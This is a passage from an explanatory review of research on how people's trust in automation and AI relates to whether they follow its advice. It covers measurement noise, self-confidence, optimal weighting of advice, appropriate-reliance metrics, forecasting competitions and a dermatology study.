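| Sharan and Romano, 113 people | Belief in one's own control | Matched suggestions in a card game | r = -0.17 (-0.34 to 0.02) |
| Milella and Cabitza, 610 people | Trust in automation | Only said what they would do or prefer | r = 0.15 to 0.26 where significant |

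## Why do trust ratings and behaviour come apart?

In the health experiment, trust in the AI's advice predicted switching only moderately. The link is usually weaker in research on automation. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that measured both people's trust in automation and their dependence on it. The average correlation across people was "quite low", so people who trust automation more do not necessarily use it more.

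Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, lists 25 correlations between trust and dependence from an earlier version of this review. They average 0.15, so trust accounts for about 2% of the variance in dependence. They range from -0.23 to 0.71, but both extremes come from small samples. Lee and Moray found the correlation of -0.23 with 18 operators, and Muir and Moray's two milk plant experiments, with six operators each, gave -0.16 and 0.71. In samples of at least 100 people, the correlations lie between -0.06 and 0.44.

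Even if the true correlation were the same in every study, samples of these sizes would give measured correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.19. Patton reports 0.27, so chance can explain about half of the variance between the results. The rest probably reflects real differences between tasks and machines.

Trust might show more clearly in how closely people watch a machine. People who trusted automation more tended to watch it less, with an average correlation of -0.31, but this comes from only 41 people in two studies. For 35 of them, Patton reports separate correlations of -0.25 for dispositional trust and -0.27 for situational trust.

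Patton and Wickens also looked at experiments in which researchers varied the automation's reliability. Higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as much as it raised dependence. At that ratio, an improvement that raised average trust by 10% would raise dependence by about 5%.

Trust and use both rise with reliability, which may lead researchers to treat one as a measure of the other. Prahl (2018) notes in *Mortal Versus Machine* that research on advice often uses the word "trust" to mean taking advice. Researchers who infer trust from behaviour in this way can't detect a difference between trust and use.

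### Experience can replace disposition

In 2008 Stephanie Merritt and Daniel Ilgen gave 255 students an X-ray screening task with an automated aid. The students answered the same six questions about trust at different times, and Merritt and Ilgen concluded that the answers reflected both dispositional trust and "history-based" trust, which comes from experience of the machine. If history-based trust comes to outweigh dispositional trust as people use the machine, as Lee and See would expect, propensity scores should predict behaviour less well over time.

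Experience can change behaviour quickly. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 123 students answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant before answering again. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations it was always right for some students, right half the time for others, and always wrong for the rest. The students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

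In the first conversation, the accurate assistant persuaded students in 80% of the cases where they disagreed, and the inaccurate one did so in 56%. By the fourth conversation, the figures were 95% and 35%. This gap of 60 percentage points leaves less room for differences in students' dispositions to affect whose advice they follow.

But experience can't explain the weak result for propensity in the health experiment, because participants saw only one piece of advice and had no record of right and wrong answers.

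Experience is also a poor explanation for the low correlations in Patton's review. Most of these correlations concern trust in a particular system, and people who rate a system after using it have already taken its performance into account, so their ratings should predict their behaviour better.

### Confidence in one's own ability

Lee and Moray found in 1992 that operators' self-confidence matters as well as their trust. In 1994 they reported that operators of the milk plant generally used automatic control when they trusted it more than their own ability to run the plant by hand, and manual control when they trusted it less. An operator who rates the automatic pump 8 out of 10 and their own skill 9 would therefore take over, while one who rates the pump 5 and their own skill 3 would leave it on automatic. Someone who saw only the trust ratings would expect the first operator, rather than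 the second, to use automatic control.

Patton found a similar pattern in a simulated warehouse and in a task where people identified hostile ships. The more people's trust in the automation exceeded their self-confidence, the more they used it.

Some arithmetic shows how much of the gap this could explain. Suppose that people's use of a machine depends only on their trust minus their self-confidence, and that trust and self-confidence vary equally from person to person. The correlation between trust and use is then:

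correlation of trust with use = square root of ((1 − correlation of trust with self-confidence) / 2)

If trust and self-confidence are unrelated, trust correlates with use at 0.71. If they correlate at 0.5, perhaps because some people are optimistic about everything, the correlation between trust and use falls to 0.50. It would fall to the 0.15 in Patton's review only if trust and self-confidence correlated at about 0.95, which is hard to believe. Self-confidence can therefore explain a good part of the gap, but something else must also be weakening the link between trust and use.

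Self-confidence seems to matter more than skill here. According to Patton, a 1995 study by Riley found that people's self-confidence influenced their use of automation, but their accuracy without help did not correlate with that use. Self-confidence can depend on incidental factors such as the order of tasks. Moray and colleagues found in 2000 that operators were more confident if they had done the job by hand before trying the automation.

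Across four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that people in conversations with AI were also harder to persuade if they had been surer of their first answer. When that answer was correct, the assistant talked an estimated 82% of people out of it if they had been 50% confident, and 60% if they had been 90% confident. Trust questionnaires measure people's views of the machine, not their confidence in their own answers, so they miss this influence.

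### The advice itself

People may also respond mainly to the advice itself, whatever they think of its source. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, asked people to forecast geopolitical events and offered them advice from different sources. People said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, and in a second study they preferred a combination of human and algorithmic advice. But these preferences did not affect how persuasive the advice was. Whether people revised a forecast depended mostly on how far the advice was from their own first answer and how confident the advisor was compared with them.

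Aydin and Malle (2024), in *Dissociated Responses to AI*, also found that legal arguments from an AI shifted people's support about as much as a human's did, although people approved of the AI less. In their first study, 196 people read about two difficult cases, including one on whether to grant a prisoner parole. They rated their support for each decision from 0 to 100, read an argument from either a "legal advisor" or an "AI legal advisor", and rated their support again. In the parole case, an argument for parole raised support by 5.1 points on average, and an argument against lowered it by 8.9. Approval was lower for the AI than for the human by 8 points in one case and 10 in the other.

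In a second study, with 211 people, the human and the AI gave opposing arguments and were again about equally persuasive. People rated the human slightly higher for competence and reliability (3.47 against 3.14) and much higher for moral qualities such as sincerity (3.48 against 2.54). Moral trust may have little to do with whether people accept an argument. In *Personalized to Persuade*, only trust in the AI's competence predicted whether people changed their decision. If so, a questionnaire that mixes the two kinds of trust would predict behaviour less well than one about competence alone.

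Aydin and Malle also report that approval of the advisor did not correlate significantly with changes in support (-0.12 in one case and 0.05 in the other). This evidence is limited by its dependence on how they scored the changes. If they counted any rise in support as positive, even when the advisor had argued against the decision, shifts towards the advice would have cancelled each other out and hidden a real link.

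The quality of the advice can also make a large difference. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence*, people accepted the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was correct and 36% when it was wrong. They accepted it 63% of the time when the AI was fairly certain and 47% when it wasn't. Each person had only one trust score, which can't reflect how that person's acceptance varied from one verdict to the next.

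Whether this lowers the correlation depends on the study's design. If everyone receives the same mix of good and bad advice, more trusting people can still follow more of it overall. In the health experiment, each person saw only one of 27 cases, so someone with little trust in AI might have switched because the advice in their case was convincing. This variation between cases could hide differences between people.

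### General questions and specific acts

General questions can be poor predictors of specific acts. In a 1979 study, Davidson and Jaccard asked women about their attitudes and recorded whether they used the contraceptive pill over the next two years. Attitude to birth control in general correlated at only 0.08 with using the pill, compared with 0.57 for attitude to using the pill during those two years.

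The health experiment shows the same progression, from a general propensity to trust technology, to trust in the system, to trust in a particular piece of advice. Questions about "technology" leave out nearly everything that matters to a decision about one patient. Even "I can trust the system" is more general than "I should follow this advice now".

General trust may still have some influence through these more specific judgements. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) examined how people judged financial advice from AI. When people's general trust in AI was one standard deviation higher, their intention to rely on the advice was 0.23 standard deviations higher. This difference fell to 0.05 once the researchers accounted for how people judged the advice itself, including its quality, its safety and how far they trusted it.

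One would expect this if general trust makes people judge the advice more favourably and those judgements then shape their intentions. It could also arise if people who liked this advice became more positive about AI in general. The link with intentions is already weak, and the link with behaviour would probably be weaker.

A general questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion predicted behaviour only slightly better. Jones and colleagues used one in their first three experiments, covering traits such as impulsiveness and attitudes to advertising. People who scored one standard deviation higher were 3.9 percentage points more likely to adopt the assistant's answer, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.09.

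Most of that came from need for cognition, since people who enjoy thinking hard were less easily persuaded. But in Waggoner and Kennedy's experiment, such people gave an algorithm's estimate more weight. The tasks may explain the difference. Waggoner and Kennedy's participants received a single number, while the assistant gave arguments that a willing reader could check for flaws, and many of those arguments supported wrong answers.

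### Using a machine for want of an alternative

Trust can guide behaviour only if people have a real choice. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey and Handley propose that a machine's errors affect people's dependence on it through trust only when the operator faces a salient choice and depending on the machine involves some risk. People may use a machine they distrust if they have no other source of help, or follow its advice without much thought if they have nothing to lose.

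Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, found examples of the first case in interviews with eight computer science graduate students. The students trusted their teaching assistants but avoided asking them questions for fear of looking incompetent. They distrusted AI but used it a lot, because it was always available and nobody would judge them. "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option," one said. The study included only eight students and didn't measure how often they used either source, so it can suggest a reason for the gap but can't show how common the gap is.

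A heavy workload might have a similar effect, as people with too much to do may lean on automation whether they trust it or not. The evidence that Patton reviewed on this is mixed:

- In one study, people with more to do trusted the automation more and acted on its warnings more often, but they relied less on its silence.
- In another, workload changed neither trust nor reliance, although busier people looked at the automated task less.
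- In a third, busier people trusted the automation less and also looked at the automated task less.

Only the third result clearly fits the idea that people under pressure stop checking a machine in spite of their doubts.

If Chancey and Handley are right, many experiments in this field underestimate how much trust matters, because participants risk little by taking bad advice. But the same experiments may also make it easier for trust to affect behaviour, because participants are usually free to ignore the machine.

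### Noise in the measures

Part of the gap may lie in the measurements. An unreliable measure of behaviour lowers the correlation just as an unreliable questionnaire does, and a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904 covers both:

observed correlation = true correlation × square root of (reliability of the scale × reliability of the behaviour)

Suppose the true correlation between trust and behaviour is 0.30, and the reliability is 0.8 for the questionnaire and 0.3 for the measure of behaviour. The product of the reliabilities is 0.24, and its square root is 0.49. Researchers would therefore expect to observe a correlation of 0.30 × 0.49, or about 0.15, the same as the average in Patton's review.

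A reliability of 0.3 may seem low, but a single yes-or-no decision can be even less reliable. Take the earlier example, in which people's chances of switching averaged 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The variance of these chances is 0.04, while the variance of one decision is 0.25, so the decision's reliability is 0.04 / 0.25, or 0.16. Adding more decisions helps:

reliability of k decisions = k × reliability of one / (1 + (k − 1) × reliability of one)

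The table shows the correlation to expect if the true figure is 0.30 and the questionnaire's reliability is 0.8.

| Decisions per person | Reliability of the behaviour | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.26 |

Researchers can also use the formula in reverse to estimate the true correlation. With the reliabilities assumed here, the correlation of 0.07 between propensity and switching in the health experiment would become 0.07 / 0.36, or about 0.2. But the correction would also widen the interval from between -0.10 and 0.23 to between -0.28 and 0.64, which rules out few correlations of interest.

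Random error doesn't explain why propensity predicted decisions so much worse than trust did in the same experiment. Both correlations were with the same decisions, so the unreliability of those decisions lowered both in the same proportion. Trust in the advice correlated five times as strongly with the decisions as propensity did. For random error to produce that difference, the propensity scale's reliability would have to be only one twenty-fifth of the trust scale's.

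The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, which is doubtful when people rate the very advice they have just acted on. Finding a case puzzling may lead someone both to switch and to trust the advice more. Ignoring this and correcting the correlation of 0.35 between trust and switching, assuming a reliability of 0.9 for the trust scale, gives an implausible 0.92.

### Two experiments with conversational AI

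Two experiments from 2026 seem to differ on how well trust ratings match behaviour towards AI. Jones and colleagues asked students how likely they would be to follow their assistant's advice in a real situation. The assistant that had been wrong four times in a row averaged 2.5 out of 7, yet students had adopted its answer in 61% of the final conversations. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence*, by contrast, trust correlated at 0.43 with accepting the AI's verdicts. Sun (2026) reprints that experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, so the correlation there is not a second result.

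The two findings are compatible, because one is about averages and the other is about differences between people. If students rate an assistant at 2.5 on average and 61% of them follow it, those who follow it may still be the ones who rated it higher. The assistants also rank in the same order by average rating and by the share of students who followed them.

| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | Average rating (1 to 7) | Final answers it won |
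|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.1 | 95% |
| Right half the time | 3.9 | 80% |
| Always wrong | 2.5 | 61% |

The 61% is also less surprising because each student's final question was one they had been especially unsure about, with an average confidence of 21%. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% of students would have changed such an answer by chance. In a later experiment, the final question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and an assistant with the same bad record persuaded only 21% of them.

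The timing of the rating may have further widened the gap between trust ratings and behaviour. Students rated the assistant after learning whether their final answer was correct. Those who had just followed it to a wrong answer had a new reason to rate it low, even if they had trusted it when they answered.

A second experiment avoids this problem because its 128 students never learned the correct answers. They were about equally likely to adopt the final answer of an assistant that had always been right (90%) and of one that had always been wrong (89%). But when asked how often the assistant had said incorrect things, they gave the accurate one 3.0 out of 7 and the inaccurate one 4.0. They had noticed some difference between the assistants that did not affect whether they adopted the final answer.

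The figures from the fact-checking experiment can't all be right. The overall correlation was 0.43, but the correlations within the three groups were negative, averaging -0.29. For both results to hold, differences between the groups would have to account for more than half of the variance in both trust and acceptance. They accounted for less than 2% of the variance in acceptance, and the researchers found no effect of group on trust.

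The most likely mistake is a reversed sign in the group results, which would fit the researchers' conclusion that more trusting people followed the AI more. But if the signs were corrected, the group correlations would average only 0.29, so the true correlation may be weaker than 0.43.

Even a correlation of 0.29 would be about twice the average in Patton's review. The study's design may partly explain the difference. Each participant judged eight claims, which gives a more reliable measure of behaviour than one final answer. Participants also chose between "Use AI prediction" and "Do more research", so they were in effect deciding whether to trust the AI. Jones and colleagues' students instead chose between two answers to a question about physics or probability. A student who thought poorly of the assistant could still find its argument better than their own guess.

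## When does giving a machine's advice more weight improve a judgement?

Even if people who trust machines gave machine advice more weight, their final answers would not always be more accurate. Moving towards the advice can help even when the machine is less accurate than the person, because their errors may partly cancel out, but moving too far can make the answer worse. How far it is best to move depends on how accurate each is and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

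### The best weight

Take the task of guessing how many coins a jar holds. Suppose that over many jars neither the person nor the machine guesses too high or too low on average, so both are unbiased. Let s be the person's typical error (the standard deviation of their errors), a the machine's typical error, and c the correlation between the two sets of errors. If the person gives the advice a weight of w, the error in the final answer is:

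final error = (1 − w) × person's error + w × machine's error

The variance of this error, which is the square of the typical final error, is:

variance = (1 − w)² · s² + w² · a² + 2w(1 − w) · c·s·a

To find the weight that makes the variance as small as possible, take its slope with respect to w and set it to zero:

−2(1 − w) · s² + 2w · a² + 2(1 − 2w) · c·s·a = 0

Solving for w gives:

best weight = (s² − c·s·a) / (s² + a² − 2·c·s·a)

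The table applies this to a person whose typical error is 10 coins, with three machines whose errors are unrelated to the person's (c = 0). The weight of 0.37 is the average Bailey and colleagues found for advisors described in neutral terms, and 0.60 represents someone more willing to follow advice.

| Machine's typical error | Best weight | Final error at 0.37 | Final error at 0.60 | Final error at best weight |
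|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.74 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 7.3 | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 9.7 | 12.6 | 8.9 |

Raising the weight on advice from 0.37 to 0.60 cuts the typical error by about a fifth with the best machine and increases it by almost a third with the worst. At a weight of 0.60, someone using the worst machine would do better to ignore its advice and rely on their own judgement, which has an error of 10. A tendency to give machines more weight can therefore make judgements more or less accurate, depending on the machine.

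The variance grows with the square of the distance from the best weight, so a change of weight helps if it brings the person closer to the best weight. Going from 0.37 to 0.60 helps whenever the best weight is above the midpoint, 0.485. For this person, the best weight is above 0.485 when the machine's typical error is below about 10.3 coins.

### When the person and the machine make the same mistakes

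Advice is less useful if the machine tends to be wrong in the same direction as the person. If the errors of the person and the worst machine in the table correlate at 0.5, the best weight is 0, because the machine adds nothing to what the person already knows. Someone who overlooked the correlation and gave the advice a weight of 0.20 would have a typical error of 10.6, slightly worse than with no advice. With the best machine, the same correlation raises the best weight from 0.74 to 0.92, because the person's guess now adds little.

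*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models when AI assistance improves or impairs decisions. The model includes "correlation neglect", the mistake of not allowing for the overlap between one's own information and the AI's predictions. Radiologists seem to make this mistake, according to a working paper by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). The working paper found that they also gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. It concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, cases should usually go either to a radiologist or to the AI, rather than to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

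People can give a machine too little weight because they underrate it or because they overrate themselves. Suppose a person's true error is 10 coins and the machine's is 6. Someone who believes their own error is 5 will give the machine a weight of 0.41 instead of 0.74. Someone who judges their own error correctly but believes the machine's is 12 will also choose 0.41, so the weight alone doesn't show which mistake a person has made.

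In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people responded weakly to AI more because they were overconfident in their own information than because they had too little confidence in the AI. If this holds more widely, propensity scales do not measure the main reason people give too little weight to good advice from machines.

### Right and wrong switches

On yes-or-no questions, what matters is whether people switch when they should. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use the cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. There are four possible outcomes:

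| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | What the person did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Followed good advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Rejected good advice |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Rejected bad advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Followed bad advice |

Schemmer and colleagues derive two measures from these outcomes. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) writes them as fractions, which in the terms of the table are:

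relative AI reliance = followed good advice / (followed good advice + rejected good advice)

relative self-reliance = rejected bad advice / (rejected bad advice + followed bad advice)

Researchers have adopted these measures quickly. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance.

Someone who becomes more willing to follow all advice will improve on the first measure and get worse on the second. Suppose a person answers 100 questions and gets 60 right at first, while the machine gets 70 right. They disagree on 30 questions, and the machine is right on 20 of these. The table shows the results of three habits.

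| Habit | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches in half of disagreements, at random | 50% | 50% | 65 |
| Switches in 70% of disagreements, at random | 70% | 30% | 67 |
| Switches to 70% of good advice and 30% of bad | 70% | 70% | 71 |

For people who switch at random, there is a simple formula:

final accuracy = first accuracy + switching rate × (machine's accuracy − first accuracy)

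For people who switch at random, switching more often raises their score if the machine is more accurate than they are and lowers it if the machine is less accurate. If the machine in the example had got only 50 answers right, switching in 70% of disagreements instead of half would have lowered the final score from 55 to 53. People who switch at random can never score higher than the better of the two, but the third person in the table does because they can tell good advice from bad.

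Whether people can tell good advice from bad depends partly on the kind of errors the machine makes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that people might learn to recognise, from random ones, which don't. If all the errors are random, the best policy is to follow the machine every time if it is better than the person on average, and never if it is worse. Judging each piece of advice separately is worthwhile only if some errors are recognisable.

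Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) show in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that accuracy can rise simply because people follow more advice. They consider an AI that makes ten yes-or-no recommendations, seven of them right. Someone who follows all ten gets seven right. If they override three, they could get anywhere from four to ten right, depending on which three they choose. Choosing at random would give an average of 5.8, so a person who overrides recommendations without being able to spot the AI's errors makes the results worse on average.

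Schoeffer and colleagues study people who see the advice before giving any answer. They argue that many real decisions work this way, and that giving a first answer can influence the second. But this design makes it impossible to calculate relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance, because both depend on a first answer.

### Do explanations help people spot bad advice?

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations made people follow AI advice more often. The increase did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Appropriate reliance rose by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Following more advice of any kind would produce such a rise if most of the advice was right, and the researchers warn against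 concluding that explanations helped anyone tell right advice from wrong.

In the earlier studies that Schemmer and colleagues review, some kinds of explanation improved appropriate reliance, while others made no difference or led people to accept more wrong advice.

Even without such aids, people can partly tell correct advice from wrong advice. In *Show me the evidence*, they accepted the AI's correct verdicts about twice as often as its wrong ones. They do much worse when an AI argues for a wrong answer. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who started with a correct answer kept it only about 40% of the time after the AI argued against it, even when they had been 90% sure. Giving the AI more weight in those cases would have made their judgements even worse.

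### Professionals who gave advice little weight

In other experiments, people gave advice too little weight. In the last of their main experiments, Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national security professionals, most government employees or contractors, with 301 online workers. Everyone estimated a person's weight from a photograph and forecast three events, before and after seeing advice that the researchers attributed to an algorithm or to people.

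The online workers gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to people's, while the professionals gave little weight to either. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate when the advice came from people, but the online workers' were more accurate when it came from an algorithm.

Logg and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. Anyone can score 0.50 on a yes-or-no event by saying 50%.

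| Event | Probability in the advice | Did it happen? | Advice's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016 | 20% | No | 0.08 |
| A North American or EU government imposes sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of 2016 | 12% | Yes | 1.55 |
| The UK invokes Article 50 to leave the EU before July 2017 | 54% | Yes | 0.42 |

The advice scored 0.68 on average, which is worse than saying 50% every time. Two of the results were also very close, with Tesla falling short by 3,770 cars and the sanctions coming two days before the deadline. If Tesla had sold slightly more, the advice on that question would have scored 1.28, and ignoring it might have looked wise. The experiment is good evidence that these professionals gave advice little weight, but three events are too few to show that this habit generally makes their forecasts worse. Logg and colleagues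 acknowledge that the two groups also differed in many ways besides forecasting experience.

Another experiment by Logg and colleagues makes it easier to judge how close people's weights were to the best ones. They told 671 people making a visual estimate that their advice came either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that used the estimates of 314 people. The average weights were 0.24 for the person and 0.34 for the algorithm. The best weight is 0.50 for one equally accurate person. For the average of 314 people whose errors are independent, the formula gives 314/315, or almost 1. People therefore gave the algorithm more weight than the person, but their weight for the algorithm was much further below the best weight.

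The figure of almost 1 is an upper limit, because averaging doesn't remove errors that people share. If everyone underestimates how much tall people weigh, the average of 314 guesses will be an underestimate too. But the average should be at least as accurate as a typical single guess, so an advice weight of 0.34 is almost certainly too low.

### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

The Hybrid Forecasting Competition tested machine advice over a much longer period. IARPA, a US agency that funds research for the intelligence services, organised it to find out whether machine forecasts could improve human ones. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial from April to November 2019 in which 1,085 people forecast the answers to 398 questions on subjects such as exchange rates, flu cases and earthquakes.

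The organisers assigned 538 people to a basic platform with no charts or machine forecasts. The other 547 used one of three versions of the research team's own platform, assigned at random. The first showed charts of past data, the second added a machine forecast, and the third also let people adjust the forecasting model. Charts and forecasts were available for 177 of the questions.

Seeing the machine's forecasts helped only modestly. Pooled forecasts from people who had seen them had a Brier score 6% better than pooled forecasts from people who hadn't, but this difference was not statistically significant on its own. Among individuals, only skilled forecasters clearly benefited. People rarely adjusted the model when they could, and having the option brought no consistent benefit.

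The machines were simple statistical models that extended past trends. They were slightly more accurate than the average person and slightly less accurate than the best method of pooling human forecasts. The machines and the people also tended to do well on different questions, and the correlation between their scores was only 0.3. An advisor like this should be quite useful. If the machine is as accurate as the person and their errors are unrelated, the best weight to give its advice is 0.50, which cuts a typical error of 10 to 7.1.

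### How much weight did the forecasters give the machines?

People in the competition gave no first answer before seeing the machine's forecast, so researchers couldn't calculate the usual weight of advice. In *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020) instead estimated what people would have said without the machine, using the forecasts of others who saw only past data. Their data appear to come from an earlier round, in which unpaid volunteers answered questions about 2018.

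Suppose people who see only the data give an event a 30% chance on average, the machine gives it 80%, and people who see both the data and the machine's forecast give it 37% on average. The second group's average is 7 points closer to the machine's forecast, out of a possible 50, which is a weight of 0.14. Giving the machine some weight should also bring people's forecasts closer together, because they all move towards the same number. For each question and period, Abeliuk and colleagues looked for the weight that best fitted both effects.

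People gave the machine's forecasts an average weight of 0.14. If the machine were as accurate as the person and their errors were unrelated, this weight would cut a typical error of 10 only to 8.7. Skilled forecasters gave the machine more weight than others did and were better at giving it more weight on questions where it was outperforming people. This may partly explain why only skilled forecasters benefited in 2019, though Abeliuk and colleagues could not tell whether recognising helpful forecasts made people more accurate or the other way round.

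Abeliuk and colleagues did not recommend a general increase in the weight given to the machine, although a weight of 0.14 looks much too low. When they simulated giving the machine more weight on every question, accuracy improved where the machine was better than most people and worsened where it was not, and the losses were somewhat larger than the gains. They concluded that people were right to rely mostly on their own beliefs unless they had good reason to expect the machine to do better. A few very bad machine forecasts, like those Benjamin and colleagues report from 2019, could explain the larger losses, because the Brier score penalises big errors heavily.

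The method estimates the average weight for a group, so researchers can't use it to test whether people with higher propensity scores gave the machines more weight.

### Using one weight for everything

The simulation suggests that the forecasters would have gained more by varying the weight than by raising it. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, studied cases where a person sometimes knows something useful that the algorithm doesn't. They suspected that people would average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm's about the same weight every time, whether or not they had such information.

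Suppose a shopkeeper gets sales forecasts from an algorithm that uses past sales. On ordinary days, the shopkeeper's typical error is 20 units and the algorithm's is 10. On days when the shopkeeper knows of a nearby festival or a closed road, the shopkeeper's typical error is 10 units and the algorithm's is 30. If the errors are unrelated, the best weight for the algorithm is 0.80 on ordinary days and 0.10 on the others.

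If the two kinds of day are equally common, a shopkeeper who varies the weight like this will have a typical error of 9.2 overall. The best constant weight, 0.33, gives a typical error of 12.9, which is 40% higher. With that weight, the shopkeeper follows the algorithm too little on ordinary days and too much on the others. Trusting the algorithm more would reduce the first mistake but make the second worse.

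Balakrishnan and colleagues ran an online experiment in which people predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm. People tended to give the algorithm's advice a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling people which information the algorithm used cut their error by 25%, even though they couldn't see how it worked. This probably helped them recognise when they had information the algorithm didn't use.

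In a third experiment, the researchers discouraged people from averaging at all and encouraged them to depart from the algorithm's prediction only on the basis of their private information. This cut the error by 34%. With this approach, the shopkeeper would accept the forecast on an ordinary day and adjust it when there is a festival or a road is closed.

### Better machines and older results

These results depend on how good the advisor was. Logg and colleagues' algorithms mostly averaged people's guesses, and the Hybrid Forecasting Competition used simple models that were about as accurate as people. Abeliuk and colleagues warn that their findings apply only where models perform similarly relative to humans. Their conclusion that forecasters should rely mostly on themselves therefore doesn't apply to a current AI system that is much more accurate than its users.

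Always giving advice the same weight can work well with one machine and poorly with another. Suppose a person's typical error is 10 and they always give advice a weight of 0.37. With an equally accurate machine, their final error is 7.3, only 3% above the lowest possible. With a new machine whose typical error is 5, the best weight rises to 0.80. If the person stays at 0.37, their final error falls to 6.6, but that is 47% above the lowest possible.

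The more accurate a machine is, the more likely it is to be right when it disagrees with a person. Suppose a person gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right, a machine gets 95% right, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the machine is right about eight times out of nine. The person should override it only with strong evidence that it is wrong, such as a relevant fact that the machine didn't have.

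## Do people who trust technology judge better with a machine's help?

Following more of a machine's advice helps only if the machine is accurate enough. People with a high propensity to trust technology therefore won't reliably judge better with a machine's help unless they can also tell when to follow its advice.

### Two predictions

Lee and See suggested that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust. They based this partly on the 1993 experiment with automation failures and partly on research about trust between people. People who readily trust others are no more gullible than those who don't, and in a 1996 study by Kikuchi and colleagues they were better at predicting who would prove trustworthy. Intelligence doesn't seem to be the reason, since Rotter found no correlation between trust in people and measures of intellect.

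Practice might explain it. People find out which strangers let them down only by giving them a chance. Users of a machine could learn the same way if they find out how its advice turned out.

The opposing view is that people who trust technology simply follow more advice, whether it is right or wrong. To compare the two views, suppose three people each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly on their own. They use two machines equally often. Machine A is right 90% of the time and machine B 50%. The table shows how often each person switches answers when a machine disagrees with them, and their final accuracy if they choose at random when to switch.

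| Person | Switches with A | Switches with B | Accuracy with A | Accuracy with B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows little | 30% | 30% | 76% | 64% | 70% |
| Follows more | 60% | 60% | 82% | 58% | 70% |
| Adjusts to the machine | 60% | 10% | 82% | 68% | 75% |

The second person follows twice as much advice as the first but is no more accurate overall, because the two machines together are only as accurate as the person. The third is more accurate by telling the machines apart. Lee and See call this ability "resolution", meaning how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability.

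Telling a machine's good advice from its bad advice is a different skill. If people who trust technology have this skill, they should follow more good advice than other people do, with a smaller increase in the bad advice they follow. If they simply follow more advice of both kinds, the two increases should be similar.

### Dermatologists and an AI that was sometimes wrong

Küper and colleagues tested this in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. They showed 223 dermatologists, with 15 years' experience on average, pictures of 24 skin lesions. The dermatologists rated each lesion from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), saw an AI's rating, and could then change their own. The researchers told them the AI was about 80% accurate. It was wrong on five lesions, which the researchers had chosen at random.

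The dermatologists made 5,352 decisions in all:

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,847 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 487 | 82 |
| Wrong | Right | 139 | 1,245 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 543 |

Accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.9%. Relative AI reliance, the share of wrong first answers that people corrected after good advice, was only 10.0% (139 of 1,384). Relative self-reliance, the share of right first answers that people kept despite bad advice, was 85.6% (487 of 569).

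Bad advice overturned 14.4% of right answers, while good advice corrected only 10.0% of wrong ones. The scoring probably makes the dermatologists look worse at telling good advice from bad than they were. Küper and colleagues counted ratings above 60 as malignant and ratings up to 40 as benign, and treated anything in between as wrong. A dermatologist who rated a malignant lesion 65 had to move 5 points towards bad advice to become wrong, while one who rated it 45 had to move 16 points towards good advice to become right. Measured by the weight of advice, the dermatologists gave slightly more weight to correct advice than to wrong advice, though both averages round to 0.1.

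### What propensity changed

The dermatologists also filled in a six-item propensity questionnaire and a questionnaire on their trust in this AI, both with five-point scales. Küper and colleagues estimated the *indirect effect* of propensity, the part of its effect on relative AI reliance that occurs through trust in the AI. The results imply that each extra point of propensity was associated with about half a point more trust, and each extra point of trust with about 5 percentage points more relative AI reliance. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about 2.5 percentage points.

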